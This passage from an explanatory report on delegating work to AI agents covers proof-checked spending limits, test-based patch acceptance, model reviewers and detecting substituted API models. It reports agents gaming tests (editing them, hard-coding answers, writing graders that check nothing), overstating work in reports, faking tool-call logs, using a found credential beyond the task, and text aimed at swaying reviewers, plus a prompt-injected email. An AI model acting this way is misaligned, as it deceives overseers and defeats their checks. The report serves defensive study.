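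The first half prevents the trick with numbers that don't exist. If the description allowed no outcome, the second half would be trivially true, and the agent could make a call whose effects nobody had described. The agent sees only part of the system, so the proof must hold for every state consistent with what it sees. The proof must also allow for changes, such as new prices, that happen while the Airlock checks it.

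In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agency's 300-euro fee is in escrow. An "expert", a language model and prompt that both sides fix in advance, rates the hotels from photos and reviews.

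The agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock returns the recorded 5. It then asks for a rating of the Aurora, gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 euros. Whether the hotel confirms or not, the total stays below 2,000 euros and every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7, so the proof succeeds.

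Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. When the agent tries, the Airlock blocks it because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't need to detect that the email is an attack. When the agent asks for its fee before the visa arrives, it can't prove that the job is complete. Once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove this, and the Airlock releases the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass before the job is complete, the family gets the money back.

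The family can't withhold the fee once the work is finished, and the agency can't collect it before then. The family also doesn't have to list every permitted action in advance. However, the session is an illustration with only schematic proofs, and it doesn't show how often a real agent would fail to find a proof for a good booking.

### What the family still has to trust

Ciliberto and colleagues say that the parties must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tools' descriptions of the world. Before signing, they can use hardware attestation to confirm which software the Airlock is running. The descriptions are harder to verify. The proof that the Aurora fits the budget assumes that the hotel charges no more than the stated amount. If the hotel adds a fee, the proof is still valid, but the family has to pay the fee. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for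 common tasks such as payments, with a named party responsible for each assumption.

The expert's ratings count as true even when they are wrong. Because each rating is recorded, the agent can't keep asking about the same hotel until it gets a better answer, but it can ask about other hotels. If the expert wrongly gives one in 20 poor hotels a rating of 7 or more, and its mistakes are independent, an agent with 20 poor partner hotels has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of ratings would help, as would requiring the family to propose the hotels.

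The contract may also not match what the family meant. Suppose the agent books all three nights for 2,000 euros and the consulate then refuses the visa. The agent has kept every condition, and the contract ends as agreed with a refund of 300 euros. The family may still owe the hotels 2,000 euros for a trip it can't take. It probably wanted a condition that every booking allow free cancellation until the visa arrives, but a proof checker would not have detected that this condition was missing.

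For the invoice job, this approach suits the payments better than the transcription. A contract could require every payment to go to an account the buyer already knows, although a rule this simple can be enforced without a proof by comparing the account numbers with a list. Lean cannot determine whether a smudged digit is a 3 or an 8. The contract would have to name a person or a model to read the digit, and the proof would be only as reliable as that reading.

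## Software patches that pass their tests

People and agents probably delegate coding to AI agents more than any other work, and they usually accept the code if it passes a set of tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Unlike Lean, which checks every step of a proof, tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include.

Suppose the delegator wants a function that flags invoices more than 30 days overdue. It writes two tests, which require the function to return "no" for an invoice 10 days overdue and "yes" for one 60 days overdue. A function with a 45-day limit passes both tests, and so does one that has no limit and just stores the two expected answers.

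A patch changes an existing program, so its tests must also show that it hasn't broken anything. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, gives an agent a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the agent's patch, according to the research group Epoch AI. One set failed before the fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass.

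### Patches that maintainers would refuse

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these tests with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to add a patch.) METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

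The maintainers accepted only 68% of these already merged patches, so their decisions are inconsistent. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that the inconsistency affects human and AI patches in the same proportion, which may not be true.

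Some of the refused patches solved the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. A delegator that needs a script for one afternoon can accept the first kind of patch. If other people will maintain the code, the delegator should put the conventions in the specification, because tests of behavior rarely check them.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half shouldn't be applied to current models. But tests of behavior don't measure code quality, however good the model is.

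Tests can also fail correct patches, but when the maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one of the problems. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks have some flaw. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change. For example, a test that requires the exact wording of an error message will fail a correct patch that words the message differently. The delegator should state in the specification everything that its tests require.

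### Passing without doing the work

An agent can also try to pass the tests without meeting the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing tests to contradict the written specification, so that agents could pass only by cheating. In one version a single expected value was wrong, and in the other the tests required two different answers to the same question. The agents were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a contradiction.

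On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value it passed only 2.9%. The agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They returned a special object that the program treats as equal to anything.
- They counted how often a test called the function and changed the answer on the second call.
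- They recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer, like the function that stores two answers about overdue invoices.

These models are more than a year old, and the rates come from tasks with no honest solution. Cheating is much rarer when an agent can succeed honestly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes an audit of the largest one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the records of 500 passing attempts and flagged 24 (4.8%) as cheating. All 24 came from 10 of the tasks.

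In eight of these cases, the agent read the expected answer in files left over from setting up the task. In five it copied the fix from the original project's public code, in five it used correct results it found in the files provided, and in four it downloaded the benchmark's own solution. It interfered with the grading in only two. Most of the cheating therefore depended on the agent having access to answers, which a delegator can often prevent by controlling the agent's files and network access.

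In one attempt, the agent had to recover data from a database but accidentally deleted the file it needed. It then found an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, located the task in a public collection and downloaded a copy of the missing file. It recovered all the data and passed. A delegator that only wanted its data back might be satisfied, but it would probably object to an agent using any credential it found. Tests of the final result don't restrict how the agent produces it, so the delegator has to limit the agent's access separately.

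### Graders that check nothing

Writing good tests takes work, so a delegator may be tempted to have an agent write those too. *K2-Horizon* did this to produce coding tasks for training its models. For each task, an agent prepared the environment for running the code and the grader for judging the solution. *K2-Horizon* accepted a grader only if it failed the original code and passed a patch known to be correct.

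An agent could meet that condition without testing anything. A script that only checks whether the patch's files exist reports failure without the patch and success with it, whether or not the code works. Other graders ran real tests but didn't use the results. In the team's first runs, the agents often took such shortcuts because these graders are much easier to write than real ones.

The team first searched the graders for patterns that suggest shortcuts, but agents got around the search by writing the same shortcuts differently. The team then had a second model read each grader and the record of its run to check that the grader started a recognized testing program, based its verdict on real comparisons, and gave different results with and without the patch. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team used the 38,000 it rated highest.

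For a separate set of 9,220 science tasks, the team also tested the graders by submitting empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers, all of which had to score zero. Some graders checked so few cases that a table of 25 stored answers earned full marks.

The opposite fault was harder to notice. If the reference solution and the grader contain the same wrong formula, the grader accepts the reference and rejects every correct answer. This was the leading cause of tasks that wrongly appeared unsolvable. The team addressed it by ensuring that the reference solution and grader shared no code for deriving the answer, and by substituting the expected answer into the original problem as a third check. If all of a delegator's subcontractors fail the same test, the delegator should check the test before refusing to pay any of them.

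### What each defense catches

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches errors. A program makes small changes to correct code, such as replacing "more than 30 days" with "more than 45 days", and runs the tests on each changed version. If the tests still pass, they are too weak to catch that change. Both tests in the invoice example would still pass, so the delegator should add tests for invoices 30 and 31 days overdue. The changed function would return "no" for the 31-day invoice and fail that test.

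The table compares mutation testing with the other common defenses.

| Defense | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the tests from the subcontractor | Edited tests and stored answers | Faults that no test covers |
| Having another party write the tests | Empty graders, and misreadings that the subcontractor would build into its own tests | Mistakes that both parties make |
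| Rerunning the tests in a clean environment | Altered tools and scores written in advance | Stored answers inside the code |
| Mutation testing | Tests too weak to notice a changed program | Requirements that neither the code nor the tests mention |
| Review by a person or a model | Poor style, special cases for tests, missing requirements | Faults that the reviewer overlooks or excuses |

Withholding the tests brought cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiments close to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still hard-code the answers. A delegator can share a few tests as examples and keep the rest hidden.

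Hidden tests lose their value if the subcontractor can learn what they contain, so the delegator should write new ones instead of taking them from a public collection. It should also be careful about what it reveals after a failed attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit with feedback on failed tests, the average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

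*K2-Horizon* reports that its most serious weakness was grading work in the same environment where the agent had earlier had administrator rights. The agent could replace the software that ran the tests, write the score file in advance, or leave a program running that changed the score later. The team removed those rights, and now clears the score folder and stops leftover programs before grading. If any of these steps fails, the attempt gets no credit. A delegator can get similar protection by copying only the source code to a fresh machine and running its own tests there.

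Code alone is not enough to reproduce a result that depends on chance, as many machine-learning results do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released their run records or random seeds, the starting numbers needed to repeat the same random choices. A delegator that commissions an experiment should require both the records and the seeds in the specification.

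Letting agents report faulty tasks can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. If the contract pays only for passing patches, a subcontractor that reports a faulty test earns nothing while one that cheats gets the full fee, so the delegator could pay something for a correct report that a test is wrong.

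### Reports that overstate the work

A patch usually arrives with the agent's report of what it changed and tested. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

In one conversation, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but after a restart the user got the same errors. The agent's new routine discarded every command that would have created a table, and the agent didn't look at the routine again until the user objected.

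Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated the task's success. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to handle such a problem.

Agents also misreport how much they have checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, 68% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete, and in 80% of those the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The table shows results for six of the models.

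| Model | Reviews covering every file | Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews that didn't mention the gap | Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
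| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had covered every file missed 32%. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so the rates are probably lower for shorter jobs.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to pass parts of the review to subagents, the models covered more files, but their reports were no more honest. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete failed to disclose the gap. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them.

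A delegator can check an agent's report against the record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a report and look for evidence of it in the record. Against human labels on 419 reports, the detector scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Much of the detector's accuracy therefore comes from telling the model what to look for.

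The record has to be genuine, though. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked tool calls, made by agents that expected a grader to read them. If the work runs on the subcontractor's computers, the delegator should treat the logs as part of the deliverable and rely on them only as far as it can check them. It is safer to have the work done in an environment where the delegator's software keeps the record.

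### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a patch faster and more cheaply than a maintainer, and it can find faults that no test covers. Its success depends heavily on the model and the task. Zhong and colleagues used two 2025 models to look for cheating in the records of their experiments. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

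Newer models find more issues. *K2-Horizon* tested 11 models on 200 mathematics papers with 717 known issues, most of them based on corrections the papers' authors later made. GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones, while the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54%. But Astra found every known issue in only 46% of the papers, and it reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models. The scoring didn't penalize false alarms, so these results don't show how much good work such a reviewer would reject.

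On average, the models found half of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the passages where the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported. Model reviewers also tend to favor longer answers, confident wording and text from their own model family, and the order in which they see two answers can affect which one they prefer.

The effect of a reviewer's mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose 20% of patches are bad, and a reviewer catches 80% of them but also refuses 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 200 are bad and 40 of those get through. Of the 800 good ones, the reviewer accepts 720. The share of accepted patches that are bad is therefore

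40 / (40 + 720) ≈ 5.3%.

The reviewer has cut the share of bad patches from 20% to about 5%, but it has also refused 80 good patches. A third of the patches it refuses are good, so the delegator shouldn't treat a single refusal as proof of poor work. The result depends on the quality of the incoming work. If half of the incoming patches were bad, 18% of the patches the same reviewer accepted would be bad.

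The delegator could require two reviewers to approve each patch. If their mistakes were independent, only eight bad patches would get through. But Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models, and with that correlation about 26 would get through.

| Review | Bad patches accepted (of 200) | Good patches accepted (of 800) | Share of accepted patches that are bad |
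|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Two reviewers, independent mistakes | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| Two reviewers, correlation of 0.56 | 26 | 688 | 3.6% |

Human reviewers also make mistakes. METR's maintainers refused 32% of the patches that their projects had already merged, although some refusals may reflect higher standards today. If a person caught 80% of bad patches but refused 32% of good ones, 6.8% of the accepted patches would be bad, and 256 good ones would go back to their authors. A delegator can make better use of limited human time by having people review the patches on which the tests and the model reviewer disagree, or those where a fault would do the most damage.

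### Deliverables that target the reviewer

A model reviewer reads whatever the subcontractor wrote, including code comments and the accompanying message, and this text can influence the verdict without improving the work. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to make a program stop relying on outdated names for its settings, but the altered test required the old names to take priority. The agent wrote code that satisfied the test and said this kept the program compatible with older versions. The reviewer, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

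Training can produce such text without anyone asking for it. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict the output of software tools. It began adding assurances of success, which raised its scores from a model judge but didn't make its predictions more accurate. They also cite tests against an older GPT-4 model in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, while attacks with a deliberate structure did better. A reviewer that resists merely persuasive text may still be vulnerable to text designed to exploit how it works.

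A hostile subcontractor could also include text that looks like instructions to the reviewer. If this lowered the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the share of bad patches among those accepted would rise from 5.3% to 12.2%. This average understates the danger, because the attacker would use the text on the patch it most wants accepted.

The delegator's first defense is to treat the deliverable as data, which means that the reviewer takes instructions only from the delegator and that everything from the subcontractor is clearly marked as material to examine. This makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out, because the reviewing model still reads both kinds of text. The reviewer should therefore have no access to passwords or payments, so that a successful attack can do no worse than produce a wrong verdict.

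The delegator can also remove the comments and the patch's message before the first review, so that the reviewer judges what the code does rather than what its author says about it. Removing comments can make honest code harder to follow, so a second review can include them. If the second verdict is more favorable, a person should look at the patch. The delegator can test its reviewer by occasionally submitting a patch it knows is bad, along with a persuasive explanation.

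Checks that don't interpret prose are the most reliable protection. A program can run hidden tests, list the files that changed, and compare the old and new versions on thousands of random inputs. The delegator should never let a reviewer's approval override a failure in one of these checks. Comparing the account numbers in the invoice table with the buyer's own list is also this kind of check, because a message hidden in a payment note can't affect it.

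## Paying a model provider whose model cannot be seen

A delegator often buys answers from a named language model through an API, which lets its software send requests and receive text. The provider charges for the model it advertises, but it can save money by answering some or all of the requests with a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware can show which model ran, but only if the provider agrees to set them up. Otherwise, the delegator has to judge which model ran from the text alone.

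### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the obvious ways to catch a provider that substitutes a different model. Asking the model its name doesn't work, because a hidden instruction can make it give another one. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that told different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish a model from a low-precision copy of itself, which is cheaper to run, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores hardly help either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its low-precision copy scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

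Substitution is even harder to detect when the provider uses the substitute for only some answers. One statistical test compares a batch of the provider's answers with a batch from the genuine model. When only 20% of the answers came from a low-precision copy of the model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest one. Token probabilities are stronger evidence, but many providers withhold them, and the delegator needs its own copy of the model to compare them against.

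Newer tests are much better at catching a complete swap. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with those from a trusted connection to the same model. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. An audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time, but flagged an honest change of temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) only 8% of the time.

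Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for partial substitution. The difficulty is that honest providers run the same model at different temperatures, with different penalties for repetition and sometimes with standing instructions of their own. The method runs each answer through the delegator's copy of the advertised model and calculates

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

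where the surprise is high if the model was unlikely to write those tokens. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together, so the method first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance out at zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, it flags the provider if there are more than seven of these in 200.

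In simulated audits using *API-TAIL*, none of 26 honest providers' endpoints failed more than 6.9% of the time. When a provider replaced 10% of its answers with another model's, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. Two earlier tests never caught the main substitutes at that rate. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the method caught this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. The method also needs the model's weights, so a delegator can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

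### What resellers deliver

Some resellers do seem to substitute models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on answers from the developers' own APIs and then tested ten commercial resellers. The classifier recognized 97% of OpenAI's own GPT-5 answers as GPT-5, but only 13% of one reseller's and 35% of another's. For five resellers, the figure was 89% or more. One of those five charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied. So besides checking the model, a delegator should check the bill, which only takes multiplying the token counts by the listed prices.

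*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers whose services had appeared in academic research. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than advertised, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove which model ran or what the operator intended.

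The opposite result, in which the model matches but the answers are poor, is more worrying for a delegator. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. A delegator that checked only the model's identity would have accepted mostly wrong answers. This is a good reason to make payment depend on the quality of the answers, whichever model produced them.

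### Payments tied to two evaluations

Evaluating every answer carefully can cost more than the answers are worth. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a free but rough first signal about the answer, such as its length, with an optional inspection. The delegator announces the contract before the provider chooses a model. For each possible signal, the contract specifies either a payment or an inspection, after which the payment depends on both the signal and the inspection result.

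The provider picks the model that maximizes

expected payment − cost of running the model,

and the delegator designs the contract to maximize

expected value − expected payment − expected cost of inspection.

Payments can't be negative. A provider caught using a poor model may earn nothing, but it has no stake to lose, so the delegator has to make good work profitable enough without relying on fines.

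In the simplest example, the provider can use a poor model that costs it nothing or a good one that costs it $1. The good model's answer is worth $2 to the delegator, and the poor model's is worth nothing. The free signal is the same for both models, but an inspection costs $1 and always reveals which one ran.

If the delegator doesn't inspect, it has to pay the same for a good answer as for a poor one. The provider will then use the poor model, so the delegator should pay nothing. If the delegator does inspect, it can pay $1 for a good answer, just enough to cover the provider's cost. The inspection costs another $1, so the delegator spends $2 on an answer worth $2. The inspection uses up the $1 of value that the trade would create if the delegator could trust the provider. If an inspection cost 40 cents, the delegator would keep 60 cents.

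### Inspecting less and promising more

The delegator could try to save money by committing in advance to inspect a random share of the answers. Suppose it inspects half of them, pays $2 for each good answer it finds and pays nothing for the rest. The provider still expects $1 per answer if it uses the good model, but inspections now cost only 50 cents per answer on average. If the delegator inspects with probability *p* and pays $1/*p* for a good answer, its gain is

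$2 − $1 − *p* × $1 = $1 × (1 − *p*).

| Share of answers inspected | Payment for an inspected good answer | Delegator's average gain per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $0 |
| 50% | $2 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $10 | $0.90 |
| 1% | $100 | $0.99 |

The delegator can always do better by lowering the inspection rate, as long as it stays above zero. At zero, the provider has no reason to use the good model, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove that this holds in general unless the delegator could do just as well without any costly inspections. Contracts with very low inspection rates are also impractical. At a rate of one in 10,000, the provider would almost always go unpaid, and the delegator would have to be able to pay $10,000 for a $2 answer.

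One remedy is to require that an uninspected answer earn at least as much as an inspected one. A best contract then always exists, but in this example it is no better than inspecting everything. If the delegator inspects half the answers, it has to promise $2 for an inspected good answer and so must also pay $2 for every uninspected one. Including the cost of inspections, it spends an average of $2.50 on a $2 answer.

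An optimal contract also exists if the delegator can't commit to an inspection rate, because the provider will then expect only the inspections that the delegator would still want to make when the time comes.

Random inspection can still save a little under either restriction. In another of the study's examples, the good model costs the provider $1 and both evaluations are unreliable. The cheapest contract without randomness costs the delegator $6.60 per answer, including inspection. Random inspection lowers this to $6.38 with capped payments and $6.32 without commitment. Most of the money is profit for the provider, because the evaluations barely distinguish the good model from the poor ones, and only a large reward gives the provider enough reason to use the good one.

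### How hard it is to find the best contract

The delegator has to decide for each signal whether to inspect, so 20 possible signals allow more than a million inspection plans. A standard method quickly finds the cheapest payments for a given plan, but choosing the plan is hard. Suppose there are many poor models, and an inspection can expose each one only after either of two signals, with a different pair for each model. The delegator then needs the smallest set of signals that includes at least one from every pair. This is a classic NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of signals grows.

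| Type of contract | Finding the best one |
|---|---|
| Fixed plan, with few models or few possible results | Fast |
| Fixed plan, with independent evaluations, to get the provider to use the most expensive model | Fast, and at most one signal and one inspection result earn a payment |
| Fixed plan, in general | NP-hard, even to get within any constant factor of the best gain |
| Fixed plan, where costlier models don't reliably get better evaluations | NP-hard, even with independent evaluations |
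| Random inspection at a committed rate, with no cap on payments | There may be no best contract, but the limit is fast to calculate |
| Random inspection at a committed rate, with capped payments | Unknown |
| Random inspection without commitment | NP-hard, even to approximate |

The first row probably covers most purchases by a single delegator, because there are usually only a handful of models it suspects a provider of using, and it can sort its evaluations into a few grades.

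### Two experiments with older models

Saig and colleagues first tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with evaluated answers from many models. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. An inspection cost 30 cents and compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The delegator gained $2 if the provider's answer was better.

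Under the best contract, the delegator inspects only short answers. It pays $0.47 for each short answer that wins the comparison and $0.03 for each long answer. GPT-4o becomes the provider's most profitable choice, and the delegator gains $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract with a fixed kind of evaluation.

GPT-4o's answers were worth $1.08 on average, compared with $0.88 for GPT-4o mini's. Inspecting every answer would cost 30 cents per answer, which is more than the 20-cent difference. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers were short, so inspecting just those costs about 3 cents per answer, averaged over all answers. The provider is paid about 5 cents on average for an answer that costs it half a cent to produce. The adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of random resamples of the prompts.

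The second experiment used six OpenAI models' results on SWE-bench, the collection of software problems described earlier. The delegator wanted the provider to use GPT-5. It saw the results of two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best plan was to run the extra tests after the model passed both of the first two. As tests became more expensive, it was better to run them only after the model failed both, and eventually not at all. GPT-5 solved 65% of the problems, so it would pass both tests about 42% of the time and fail both about 12% of the time. The second plan therefore requires the extra tests far less often. It also gives an honest but unlucky provider another chance to earn a payment.

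The larger set of tests matters because GPT-5 mini solved 60% of the problems at an eighth of GPT-5's cost. If the delegator paid only when the first two tests passed, it would have to pay about 5.7 times the cost of running GPT-5 before the provider would prefer GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 is twice as likely as GPT-5 mini to pass all eight tests in the larger set, so if the delegator paid only when all eight passed, it would have to pay about 1.8 times the cost of running GPT-5, plus the cost of the tests.

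The models and prices in both experiments are old (the models date from 2023 to 2025), so a delegator shouldn't copy the payments. To set its own, it would need to know in advance how often each model gets each result, and be a large enough customer to negotiate terms. Providers don't necessarily lose from such contracts. In the coding experiment, the provider's profit generally fell as the second set of tests grew, but in the first experiment the delegator would not have paid for GPT-4o at all without inspections.

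### A provider that learns the signal

Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to exploit a signal such as length, and their AlpacaEval contract seems easy to exploit this way. A long answer earns 3 cents and a short one that wins earns 47 cents, so a provider could tell a cheap model to keep every answer under 250 characters. It would then earn more than an honest provider as long as at least about one in ten of its answers won the comparison. In the data, even GPT-3.5 Turbo's short answers won 22% of the time, although answers forced to be short might do worse. The delegator would also have to pay for an inspection every time.

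The same approach could work for the invoices if the free signal were harder to fake. Suppose a program tests whether the line items add up to the totals, and 90% of honestly produced tables pass. The delegator pays $200 for each table that passes, without inspecting it. It checks 80 records in each of the others and pays if at most two are wrong. Inspections then cost an average of $4 per honest batch, compared with about $21 for random audits using the same sample. Honest work is more profitable than using the $20 model as long as that model's tables pass the free test less than about 49% of the time. But a subcontractor that knew the rule could change the amounts until they added up, so the delegator should also inspect some of the tables that pass.

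### Many providers and the worst outcome

The contracts above assume that a provider who earns the same from two models chooses the one the delegator prefers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about an auditor facing many people who report facts about themselves, such as applicants for benefits or loans. If several patterns of reporting are stable, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their own report, the paper assumes that the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

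The same mathematics can describe providers that declare which grade of model they run. In Das and colleagues' two-type example, half of the providers have a premium model and half have a standard one. The delegator pays $2 for a premium answer worth $4 to it, and $1 for a standard answer worth $3. A mislabeled answer is worth nothing. An audit costs $1 and always exposes a false label, and a provider caught falsely claiming the premium grade pays a $4 penalty.

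If the delegator audits a share *a* of premium claims, a standard provider expects $2 − *a* × $4 from lying and $1 from telling the truth, so it prefers the truth when *a* is above 25%. At 26%, all standard providers are honest and the delegator gains an average of $1.87 per answer. The gain rises toward $1.875 as the rate falls toward 25%. At exactly 25%, standard providers are indifferent, so in the worst case they all lie and the gain drops to $0.25. Again there is no exact optimum, but this time the delegator loses almost nothing by auditing slightly more than the threshold. For the same reason, it should pay slightly more than the break-even amount in an adaptive contract.

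With more than two grades, providers below some threshold grade all make the same false claim, and those above it are honest. For ten grades, an algorithm therefore has to compare only about 100 audit policies to get as close to the best possible result as the delegator likes. A higher penalty or a larger stake allows fewer audits.

A fixed audit budget causes a different problem. Suppose there are 100 providers, and 50 of them claim the premium grade when all are honest. Auditing a quarter of those 50 takes about 13 audits. But if the delegator can afford only 25 audits, all 100 providers can claim the premium grade at once, and none of them faces more than a 25% chance of an audit. The delegator has to be able to pay for more than 25 audits, even though it would normally use about half that number.

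This model of coordination allows providers to settle on a bad outcome together, but it assumes that none of them will accept a loss to hurt the delegator or share its profits with the others. It also assumes that an audit always catches a false label. If an audit based on the provider's answers caught 69% of false labels, a rate *API-TAIL* met or exceeded in most settings with partial substitution, the delegator would have to audit 36% of premium claims instead of 25%. If it caught only 7%, the delegator would have to audit every claim and raise the penalty from $4 to more than $14.

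## Public reputation records for AI agents

A delegator hiring a subcontractor for the first time has no experience with it, but earlier customers may. ERC-8004 is a technical standard for sharing their experience on Ethereum and similar blockchains, where anyone can read an entry and nobody can delete it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the first version in *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. It has separate registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks of agents' work.

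### Making and reading an entry

To register an agent, its owner sends a transaction to the identity registry and receives a numbered token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where the agent takes requests. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's record goes with it.

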